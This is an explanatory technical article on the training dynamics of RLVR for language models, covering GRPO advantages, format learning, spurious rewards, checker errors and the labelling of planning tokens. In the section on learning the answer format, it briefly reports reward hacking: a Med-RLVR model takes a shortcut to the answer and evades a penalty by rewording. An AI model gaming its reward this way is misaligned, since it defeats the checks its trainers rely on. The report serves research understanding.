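# Training phases in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for language models

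## How a verifiable-reward run works and what counts as a phase

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks them right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the right ones become more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, because a script can compare a number with an answer key or run code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. *Tulu 3* modified an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network scores each answer. It replaced that network with a function that gave correct answers 10 points and all others zero.

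RLVR starts from a pretrained model that can usually solve some of the problems already. Researchers disagree about what the extra training changes, and in what order. Several groups have reported that a run passes through phases in which the model first learns to present answers in the required format, then makes fewer mistakes in routine steps such as arithmetic, and then changes how it plans a solution. Whether a given run fits that description depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

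### One training step

In the best-known run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives enough detail to follow a single step.

1. The trainer draws 32 questions and puts each into a template, which asks for the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, 512 in all. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to the probabilities it has computed.
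3. A program scores each attempt. An accuracy reward depends on the final answer and a format reward depends on the tags. The two count equally.
4. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other 15 at the same question and computes its advantage, a number that expresses how much better or worse than the group it did.
5. The algorithm changes the model's parameters, making the tokens of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.

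Two safeguards limit how much step 5 can change the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has moved outside a set band around its old value. A penalty term grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

A "step" is one update of the parameters. The amount of training per step varies, so step 500 in one paper can be a very different point from step 500 in another. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches, which gave 16 updates per round of sampling. In the earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it used 64 attempts per question, 1,024 per batch and one update per round.

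### From rewards to advantages

*DeepSeekMath* introduced the algorithm that most of these studies use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Its predecessor, PPO, trains an extra network to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO does without that network and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. For attempt i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

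where the mean and the standard deviation run over the attempts at one question.

Take four attempts, one correct, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times; their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Without the division, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25. (Code that averages the squared distances over three instead of four gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.)

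| Correct attempts out of 4 | Standard deviation | Advantage of right / wrong attempts, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no signal | no signal |
| 1 | 0.433 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.433 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue against dividing by the standard deviation. It is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so dividing by it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one question equals a direction (towards the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones) multiplied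 by the standard deviation under GRPO, and by its square under Dr. GRPO. A question with one correct attempt in a group of four therefore gets 87% of the weight of an evenly split question under GRPO and 75% under Dr. GRPO. With one correct attempt in a group of sixteen, the figures are 48% and 23%.

A group of attempts provides no learning signal under either rule if all of them succeed or all of them fail. If the model solves a question with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question that the model solves 5% of the time and a group of eight, that is about 66%. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% for groups of eight across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. As the model improves, some questions start to produce a mix of successes and failures and others stop, so the questions the model learns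 from change during the run even if the dataset stays the same.

The formula also treats every kind of reward alike. Suppose all four attempts are wrong but two use the required tags. If format and correctness have equal weight, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two attempts had been correct. A model can therefore learn formatting from a problem it cannot solve. A run with no separate format reward may still reward format indirectly, because a checker that looks for the answer in a box gives no reward to a correct answer outside it.

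GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an attempt. When a solution is correct, GRPO reinforces its arithmetic, its choice of method and its closing tag equally. The algorithm doesn't schedule routine skills before planning, so if a run shows that order, it must come from the model, the problems or the experimenters' settings.

### What the curves measure

Training reward is the average score of the attempts. When it rises, the attempts are satisfying the scoring rules more often, but the average doesn't show which rules, and accuracy may not have risen as much. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) trained three models on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. Most of the gains came within about 500 steps. A model with 7 billion parameters ended with the highest reward, but one with 1.5 billion had the highest accuracy.

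Accuracy can be strict, counting an attempt only if it is correct and in the required format, or lenient, counting a correct answer in any format. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, graded attempts both ways and separately recorded how often the required wrapper appeared. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 40% of the time throughout a run, while the share of attempts in the right format climbs from 10% to 90%. If correctness and format are independent, strict accuracy rises from 4% to 36% while lenient accuracy stays at 40%. A rise in strict accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of better problem solving.

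A rise in accuracy under a lenient grader is better evidence, although lenient graders can miss answers too. The choice of grader can greatly change the measured gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took stored answers to 500 multiple-choice science questions from a base model and its RLVR-trained successor and graded them twice. The gain was 30.6 points when the grader read only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the running text.

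Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, and pass@1 is average accuracy. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries has a pass@256 of 92%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use large values of k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. When pass@1 rises and pass@256 does not, the model has become more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. Faulty reasoning can also reach the right answer, especially over many tries, so a high pass@k does not prove sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest GSM8K problems that their base model solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25, which suggests that lucky guesses played a small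 part there.

Response length is the average number of tokens in an attempt. Liu and colleagues found that some of the rise in length that many people have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning comes from the original form of GRPO, which divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong attempt with an advantage of −0.58 therefore carries a penalty of 0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, length no longer kept climbing after reward gains had slowed, and wrong answers on the test sets became much shorter. A fall in length is ambiguous too, because shorter attempts may be more efficient or may just leave out useful checks. The response limit, which is the maximum number of tokens an attempt may use during training, also keeps the average down.

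Perplexity and token entropy both measure the model's confidence. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually appear in a text. A value of 4 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had faced four equally likely options at each token. Token entropy takes into account all the possible next tokens. It is −Σ p log p over the candidates at each position, averaged over positions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides perplexity by its value at the start of training to compare how fast it changes for different kinds of token.

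Falling perplexity shows growing confidence, which may be misplaced. Falling entropy shows that the choice of next token has narrowed, but the model may still be trying different approaches. Wang and colleagues point out that most tokens in a solution belong to routine steps and dominate the average entropy, so the average can fall while the few phrases that direct the solution become more varied. A rise in entropy is also ambiguous, since it may come from useful exploration or from noise.

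### What counts as a phase

A phase is a stretch of one training run in which one measured quantity changes the most. A phase boundary is the span of steps in which that quantity levels off and another begins to move. If format compliance levels off between steps 40 and 60 while lenient accuracy starts to climb, the boundary covers those twenty steps, and the two phases overlap.

Under this definition, a run's phases depend on which curve is used. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) divides a run into a rising stage, with quick gains and falling entropy, and a plateau with marginal gains. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes outputs that first shrink and later lengthen. Both descriptions can fit the same run but place the phase boundaries at different steps, and neither length nor entropy alone is enough to identify which skill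 the model was learning at the time.

Researchers also differ on whether "phase" should imply a sudden change. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses "phase transition" for any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for qualitative shifts in general, without assuming that they are discontinuous or that behaviour and internal workings shift together. The looser usage seems to suit RLVR better, because the order of changes and their abruptness are separate questions. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the total strengthening of the internal features they tracked took place in the first 50 steps, yet the change looked smooth across 13 checkpoints (saved copies of the model). *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that straight lines fit the movement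 of weights and outputs fairly well, with an R² above 0.7. That is evidence against a violent break, though a fit of that quality still allows for bends. Checkpoint spacing also affects how abrupt a change looks, since a transition that takes 60 steps will look sudden if checkpoints are saved every 200 steps.

Engineers often use "phase" or "stage" differently, to mean a planned part of the training pipeline. The *Tulu 3* developers ran RLVR after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and after a round of training on human preferences. DeepSeek built its released model, DeepSeek-R1, by alternating fine-tuning with two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the second round, it added preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for advanced science questions, for which engineers scheduled 300 steps of "format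 alignment" before about 5,000 steps of longer training. During the longer training, they introduced harder questions whenever the accuracy reward stayed above 0.7 for around 20 steps.

Evidence that phases arise from learning has to come from a single uninterrupted run, preferably one with fixed data, rewards and limits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training comes closer to this than DeepSeek-R1's, although DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's response limit partway through.

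The most commonly reported sequence of phases (format, then execution, then planning) is best treated as a hypothesis, because it combines findings from studies that measured different things. Wang and colleagues describe two overlapping phases, execution and then planning, and count formatting as part of execution. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), for example, supports a separate formatting phase at the start. In its experiments on models that call software tools, the share of correctly formatted attempts rose sharply and levelled off in the first steps of training.

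If the combined sequence is right, format compliance should level off while routine steps are still improving, and confidence in those steps should level off before planning becomes more varied. The same order should appear in different model families under a fixed schedule. Wang and colleagues found that the execution phase was short or missing in some stronger models, an exception that still needs explaining. The rest is hard to test because, as *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes, no program can check the intermediate steps of reasoning in ordinary language. Most studies therefore infer which skill improved from indirect signs, such as how often certain phrases recur.

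## The early reward jump and learning the answer format

In many RLVR runs, the reward rises steeply at first and then more slowly. Much of the early rise often comes from the model learning to put its answers where the checker extracts them, rather than from improvement in mathematics.

An attempt earns credit only if its answer is right and the checker can find it, so

strict accuracy = lenient accuracy × share of correct answers that the checker can read.

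A rise in either factor raises the reward. This table uses invented numbers to show how differently the two factors can behave in one run.

| Step | Lenient accuracy | Share of correct answers the checker can read | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 50 | 31% | 90% | 28% |
| 500 | 40% | 98% | 39% |

In the first 50 steps, strict accuracy rises by 22 of its eventual 33 points, while lenient accuracy rises by only one of its eventual 10. Nearly all the improvement in solving problems comes later, but someone who saw only the reward would think that the model had done most of its learning early.

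The share of readable answers depends on the checker as well as the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors. Rule-based math checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of right ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. A model that has learned to use the tags may therefore keep gaining reward by learning the notation the checker accepts, and a curve that only tracks tags would not show this.

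### Inside one model during the jump

Du and colleagues give the most detailed account of the early jump. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, with GRPO on math problems for 600 steps. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, giving 13 checkpoints including the untrained model. An attempt earned the reward only if its answer was numerically correct and appeared inside answer tags or a box.

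Du and colleagues tracked changes inside the model with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the activity in one layer of the model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a new paragraph starts here". Du and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on activity pooled from all 13 checkpoints, froze it, and ran every checkpoint through it, a method they call Fixed-SAE Track. Sharing an autoencoder makes features comparable across checkpoints. If each checkpoint had its own, feature 500 in one would be unrelated to feature 500 in the next. They relied most on the autoencoder for layer 27 of 28, which has 12,288 features, 32 of them active at once. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

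Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that weakened respond to connecting text and to the objects and units named in the problem. Du and colleagues interpret this as a change in how the model lays out its reasoning, although more arithmetic operators could also mean more calculation.

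They then compared strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the tag-rate (the share of solutions with a valid wrapper). The lenient grader looked for a box, then for answer tags, and if it found neither, it took the final number.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Trained with RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

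The checker could credit only 18% of the model's correct answers before training (5.0 / 27.5) and 57% afterwards. If only that share had changed, with lenient accuracy still at 27.5%, strict accuracy would have reached 15.6%, so better formatting alone accounts for about 85% of the gain in strict accuracy. On one GSM8K problem about DVDs, for example, the untrained model worked out the right answer, 7, but got no credit because it left off the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included them.

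The last row of the table comes from a steering test. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened features to the untrained model's layer 27 activations as it generated text, without changing its weights. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Random directions produced no such peak, and doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero. This is good evidence that the features cause the formatting gain, but much weaker evidence about problem solving. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, and those for lenient accuracy overlap so heavily that neither steering nor training clearly changed it.

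The learned formatting also carried over to other problems. A model trained on GSM8K gained 13 points of strict accuracy but only 3 points of lenient accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Worked examples in the prompt can replace some of the training. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, about 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning without examples, which brought it to 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, they raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, about 36% of the gain from training, which brought it to 61.4%. The examples show the model how to set out a solution as well as where to put the answer, so these shares are probably upper limits on the part of the gain due to the answer format alone.

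The first 50 steps accounted for 86% of the feature strengthening, most of it in formatting features. Features tied to the content of the reasoning changed later. This supports the idea that the model learns the format first, but step 50 was the first checkpoint after the start, so the data can't show how long the formatting took to learn or what else happened in those steps.

Du and colleagues also looked for a later gain in problem solving. Their 600-step run had seemed to level off, which they attribute to a schedule that shrank the learning rate. They resumed training from the plateau for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, and report that lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% and tag-rate reached 98.3%. Strict accuracy also ended at 40.8%, so the checker could parse essentially every correct answer, and any further gain would require solving more problems.

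The text attributes the starting score of 30.0% to the plateau checkpoint, but the table labels it "base", and the strict accuracy and tag rate beside it (5.0% and 10.8%) look like the untrained model's. The gain may therefore cover all of training, not just the part after the plateau. Most of it probably still came late, since lenient accuracy was only 30.8% after the short run. The gain is also small in absolute terms, since on 120 problems it would be a rise from 36 solved to 49.

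Even real gains of this kind may reflect greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Du and colleagues picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once.

### Runs with separate format and accuracy curves

In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on logic puzzles and questions that require combining several facts. The models were trained to alternate between thinking and giving partial answers, each in its own tags, with separate rewards for format and accuracy. The format reward levelled off quickly while the accuracy reward kept rising, and the same happened when the models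 did all their thinking before answering. The models could already follow the template to some extent before training, which helps to explain why the format reward levelled off so quickly.

Reward follows a similar pattern in medical question answering. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) describe a low initial reward, a sharp rise that they attribute to format, and then gradual growth. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could improve a lot by presenting its answers differently. It scored 13.4% on multiple-choice questions with a plain prompt and 31.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. On open-ended versions of such questions, where another model judged the answers, it scored 43.2%, so the first score evidently understated its medical knowledge. After RLVR, it scored 39.3% on the multiple-choice questions.

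Removing the separate format reward hardly changed final accuracy (39.3% against 39.6%). The model may still have learned the format indirectly, through the accuracy reward.

Learning the answer format doesn't always lead to better reasoning. *Med-RLVR* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter base model learning medical multiple-choice questions. At first it wrote brief, unstructured responses that broke the format. Later it followed the format fully and reasoned more concisely. Then it took a shortcut, stating the answer at the start of its "thinking" and explaining it afterwards. The researchers tried to penalise this, but the model switched to other wordings that revealed the answer early. Du and colleagues saw something similar in one heavily trained run, where solutions to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 as the model learned to write only the answer, in tags. Reward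 stayed high, and on new problems the model still wrote solutions of normal length.

How long format learning takes depends on the starting model and on what "format" covers. *Med-Scout* (2026) trained models to interpret medical images and rewarded two aspects of format. All the models quickly earned the full reward for basic output rules, such as separating items with commas. General-purpose Qwen3 models scored high from the start on the structure of thinking and answer tags, while specialist medical models needed about 3,600 steps. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), the model had learned its tags in an earlier round of training, so reinforcement learning had no formatting phase. The format reward was high from the first step, and the accuracy reward rose from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

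### Rewarding format alone

A more direct way to measure the contribution of format is to train with a reward that depends only on format. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* as a control for their own method, RENT, which needs no answer key and rewards the model for confidence, measured as low token entropy. They trained six models with the format-only reward and tested them on five benchmarks to check that RENT did more than teach formatting.

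Training with only a format reward raised the score in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.1 and 11.5 points and by 2.8 on average. RENT raised scores by 5.7 points on average and did better than the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations. Taken at face value, these averages mean that format accounts for about half of RENT's improvement.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a random reward of 0 or 1 for each attempt, and this comparison complicates that interpretation. In the table, AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

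| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Confidence (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |

The random reward produced almost the same scores as the format reward, which suggests that the format reward's gains did not come from teaching format. Alibaba had already trained this model to follow instructions, so it may have formatted most attempts correctly from the start, which would have left few groups with a learning signal. The small gains in both rows may then be noise, or an effect that training has whatever the reward. The control is still useful for its original purpose, since RENT's gains on AMC and AIME are far larger than those from either reward.

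### Templates

A base model's starting score depends heavily on the template around the question. Before any reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math models with three prompts. The first used DeepSeek's template, which has separate tags for reasoning and answer (the "R1 template"). The second used a Qwen template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The third contained only the question. They averaged the scores over five math benchmarks.

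| Model | R1 template | Qwen template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

With the R1 template, the larger model went from solving more than a third of the problems to almost none. Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model under each of the three conditions. Given a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Reinforcement learning therefore appeared to add about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 points without a template, even though the model was the same and the final scores were nearly equal. They conclude that the template first destroys ability, which training then rebuilds.

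In this rebuilding, the model learns more than where to put its answers. A template changes what the model writes, so an unfamiliar one can make the solution itself wrong, and a lenient grader would not recover the lost points. The choice of training questions also affected the results. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions led to a lower plateau. With the Qwen template, training on the easy problems of GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that when the template suits the model, training reinforces reasoning the model already has.

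Whether a template does damage also depends on the model. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more reliably with the R1 template, because without a template they tended to continue the text of the question. Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on text that included questions joined to their answers.

### Spurious rewards

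In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding any response that contained a boxed answer added 13.8 points, rewarding attempts at random added 21.4, and rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers.

On this model and benchmark, a pure format reward produces a little under half of the gain from correct rewards. But the random reward, which doesn't depend on format, produces almost three quarters, so learning to box the answer can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute the random reward's effect to clipping. GRPO's clipping limits are proportional to a token's old probability. With a 20% band, a token at 1% reaches its limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random rewards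 push token probabilities both up and down, and clipping cuts off more of the upward pushes on rare tokens. Over many updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do, which raises accuracy if those habits include good ways of solving problems.

That condition held for Qwen2.5-Math but not for several other models. OLMo-2 7B, for example, improved only with correct rewards. A follow-up by the same group, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

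Critics have proposed memorization as another source of the gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination makes such results unreliable, because if benchmark problems were in the pretraining data, a spurious reward may only help the model recall their answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extends this argument by hypothesizing that training on spurious rewards switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

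Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree in part. They find that clipping under random rewards lowers entropy, making the model more deterministic, but that lower entropy alone does not improve accuracy. They also offer a model of how spurious rewards can help without contamination. They note that researchers had found contamination in Qwen2.5-Math only for evaluation sets such as MATH-500, and that the model's listed sources do not include their own training data. This supports their choice of training data, but leaked test problems could still have inflated the MATH-500 scores that started the debate.

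*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports experiments that train OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a math problem. The model responded differently in the two cases, although neither the reward nor the string contained anything to learn from. The proposed explanation is that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, including a format for the final answer, which some random updates then reinforce. On this account, the gain depends on what the starting model can already produce from its prompt.

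These explanations are compatible, and how much each one accounts for probably differs by model and benchmark. An early jump on a Qwen2.5-Math model is therefore weak evidence of any particular skill, because format, old habits and memorised answers could all contribute. Separating them requires a lenient grader, a random-reward control and a benchmark newer than the model.

### Tina's turning point

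The point where format learning ends may also be detectable. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In most runs, they rewarded accuracy and format separately, giving accuracy twice the weight of format.

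In most of these *Tina* runs, the format reward peaked or became unstable at about the same time as the length of attempts reached a minimum, after which the length often began to rise again. The checkpoint with the best benchmark scores came at or shortly before this turning point. *Tina* hypothesizes that LoRA quickly teaches the model the form of a good solution while leaving its knowledge intact, and that training further after the form has settled brings no more benefit and may do harm. No experiment in the paper tests this directly.

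The link to the best checkpoint is weaker than it looks. In the most successful run, the average score over six benchmarks was 43.6% at step 400, 50.6% at step 450 and 43.1% at step 500. The model is unlikely to have gained and lost that much ability within 100 steps. One of the six benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, of which the three checkpoints solved 8, 13 and 6. The "best checkpoint" is the highest of 17 such noisy scores, and a different checkpoint could easily score highest if someone repeated the evaluation. Some later declines do seem real. In a longer run, accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH-500 fell from 86.2% at step 1,000 to 75.0% at step 2,500, before partly recovering.

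The accuracy reward drifted gradually, with no turning point, while the format reward and response length changed direction. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that the model could already solve many of the problems and was mainly learning how to present its work. Accuracy and format are also scored separately, so an attempt can lose its format reward and keep its accuracy reward.

The explanation may also be more mundane. Each update used 32 attempts, four at each of eight questions, so the accuracy curve is noisy enough to hide a modest bend. Format and length may have changed direction together because responses were limited to 3,584 tokens, and an attempt that reaches the limit before its closing tag fails the format check. If most attempts that long would have been wrong anyway, cutting them off would change the format reward a lot and the accuracy reward very little.

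## How tokens are sorted into planning and execution

The same word can be part of a plan or a calculation, so sorting tokens into planning and execution is harder than checking whether an answer is in the required box, which a script can do. Any claim that a model learns routine steps first and planning later therefore depends on how researchers sort the tokens.

The main evidence for that order comes from Wang and colleagues, who sort tokens by the phrases they appear in. They call a short phrase a "strategic gram" if it directs the solution by making a deduction ("we can use the fact that"), branching off ("let's try a different approach") or going back ("but the problem mentions that"). Tokens inside a strategic gram count as planning, and all others count as execution.

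### Building the list of phrases

The procedure finds strategic grams by looking for phrases that recur across many solutions.

1. Wang and colleagues sample solutions from the model at different points in training and keep the successful ones.
2. They extract every run of three to five consecutive words. A ten-word sentence contains 21 such runs.
3. They embed the phrases, which means converting each one into a list of numbers so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then group neighbouring phrases into clusters.
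4. For each cluster, they count the solutions that contain at least one of its phrases.
5. They keep the 20% of clusters with the highest counts. The phrases in these clusters are the strategic grams.
6. They label every token inside one of these phrases as planning.

Steps 4 and 5 assume that a phrase like "let's try a different approach" fits almost any problem, while "add 5 to both sides" needs a particular equation. Counting solutions instead of occurrences also prevents one repetitive solution from pushing a phrase up the ranking. But frequency is an imperfect sign of planning, since stock phrases such as "the final answer is" also appear in all kinds of solutions.

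Another version of the paper describes a different selection process, in which Gemini 2.5, a Google model, classified the extracted phrases as strategic or not, and the researchers then read through attempts and added phrases it had missed. This would filter out some stock phrases, but it makes the list depend on the judgement of Gemini and the researchers.

### Labelling a short solution

Suppose the problem is to find every x for which |x − 2| = 5. Suppose also that the clustering of 100 correct solutions to various problems produced ten clusters, including these four (the counts are invented):

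| Phrases in the cluster | Solutions containing one | Among the top 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| "let's consider the case", "consider the case where" | 62 | yes |
| "we need to check", "let me check that" | 48 | yes |
| "the value of x" | 31 | no |
| "add 5 to both sides" | 4 | no |

With the planning tokens in bold, a labelled solution looks like this:

> **Let's consider the case** x ≥ 2. Then x − 2 = 5, so x = 7. But **we need to check** the other case. Then 2 − x = 5, so x = −3. The final answer is 7 and −3.

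If each word, number and symbol counts as one token, and punctuation is ignored, 8 of the 42 tokens are planning tokens. The other 34 include the arithmetic, but also "The final answer is", which presents the result, and "x ≥ 2", which is arguably the most important planning decision in the solution. If the model had written down the two equations without announcing the cases, the solution would have followed the same plan but contained no planning tokens.

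### Four measures

Once the tokens have labels, Wang and colleagues follow four quantities through training.

Relative perplexity is a token class's perplexity divided by its starting value. If execution tokens go from a perplexity of 1.25 to 1.10 and planning tokens go from 3.00 to 2.64, both classes have a relative perplexity of 0.88, even though the planning tokens had more room to improve. Because perplexity cannot fall below 1, relative perplexity could fall no lower than 0.80 for these execution tokens but could fall to 0.33 for the planning tokens. A curve for execution tokens may therefore flatten simply because the model has almost no uncertainty left about them.

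Token entropy, here averaged separately for planning and execution tokens, is closely related to perplexity. When the text is sampled from the model's own unmodified probabilities, the average negative log-probability of the chosen tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity, equals the average entropy, apart from sampling noise. In that case, if entropy and perplexity fall together, this is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

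Semantic entropy measures how varied the strategic grams are. If gram i makes up a share pᵢ of all the strategic grams in a set of attempts, semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. (Elsewhere, the term usually refers to uncertainty about the meaning of whole answers.) Suppose that the list has five phrases and that each of two checkpoints produces 100 of them:

| Strategic gram | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
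|---|---|---|
| "let's consider the case" | 70 | 30 |
| "we can use the fact that" | 15 | 25 |
| "we need to check" | 10 | 20 |
| "let's try a different approach" | 5 | 15 |
| "but the problem mentions that" | 0 | 10 |
| **Semantic entropy (bits)** | **1.32** | **2.23** |

With base-2 logarithms, the early sum is 0.36 + 0.41 + 0.33 + 0.22 = 1.32 bits, the same as for 2.5 equally common phrases. The late figure corresponds to 4.7 equally common phrases, close to the maximum of five.

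Conditional entropy measures how varied the routine steps are after a strategic gram. It is the entropy of the phrases that follow each gram, averaged over the grams in proportion to their frequency. Suppose 60% of strategic grams are "let's consider the case", followed equally often by "x is positive" and "n is even", and the other 40% are "we need to check", always followed by the same words. The entropy is 1 bit after the first gram and 0 bits after the second, so the conditional entropy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits. Comparing conditional entropy with semantic entropy shows whether the model is varying its strategic phrases or the steps that follow them.

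### What semantic entropy can miss

Semantic entropy depends only on the proportions of different strategic grams, so it doesn't measure how much planning there is. If the late checkpoint produced 1,000 strategic grams in the same proportions, its semantic entropy would still be 2.23 bits.

Semantic entropy can also rise when only the wording changes. Suppose half of the 30 uses of "let's consider the case" became "let's look at the case", and the list counted the two phrases separately. It would rise by 0.3 bits with no new strategy. Counting clusters instead of phrases would reduce this problem, as long as the two phrases were in the same cluster.

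Semantic entropy also pools different problems, so it can be high for a model that always splits geometry problems into cases and always works backwards on algebra problems, even if the model never tries two approaches to the same problem. A rise could therefore reflect better matching of method to problem or more exploration, and either might improve accuracy.

The way the list is built may also favour a rise. Since the solutions come from different points in training, the list can include phrases the model adopts only late in the run. It also leaves out phrases that appear only in failed attempts, which the model may use most at the start. Both effects may be small, but a list built only from the untrained model's solutions would be a useful check.

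### Problems with the two classes

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that counting formatting as execution is a simplification. When a model assigns higher probability to its answer tags, the perplexity of its execution tokens falls even if its arithmetic hasn't changed. A fall in perplexity alone therefore can't distinguish a formatting phase from an execution phase.

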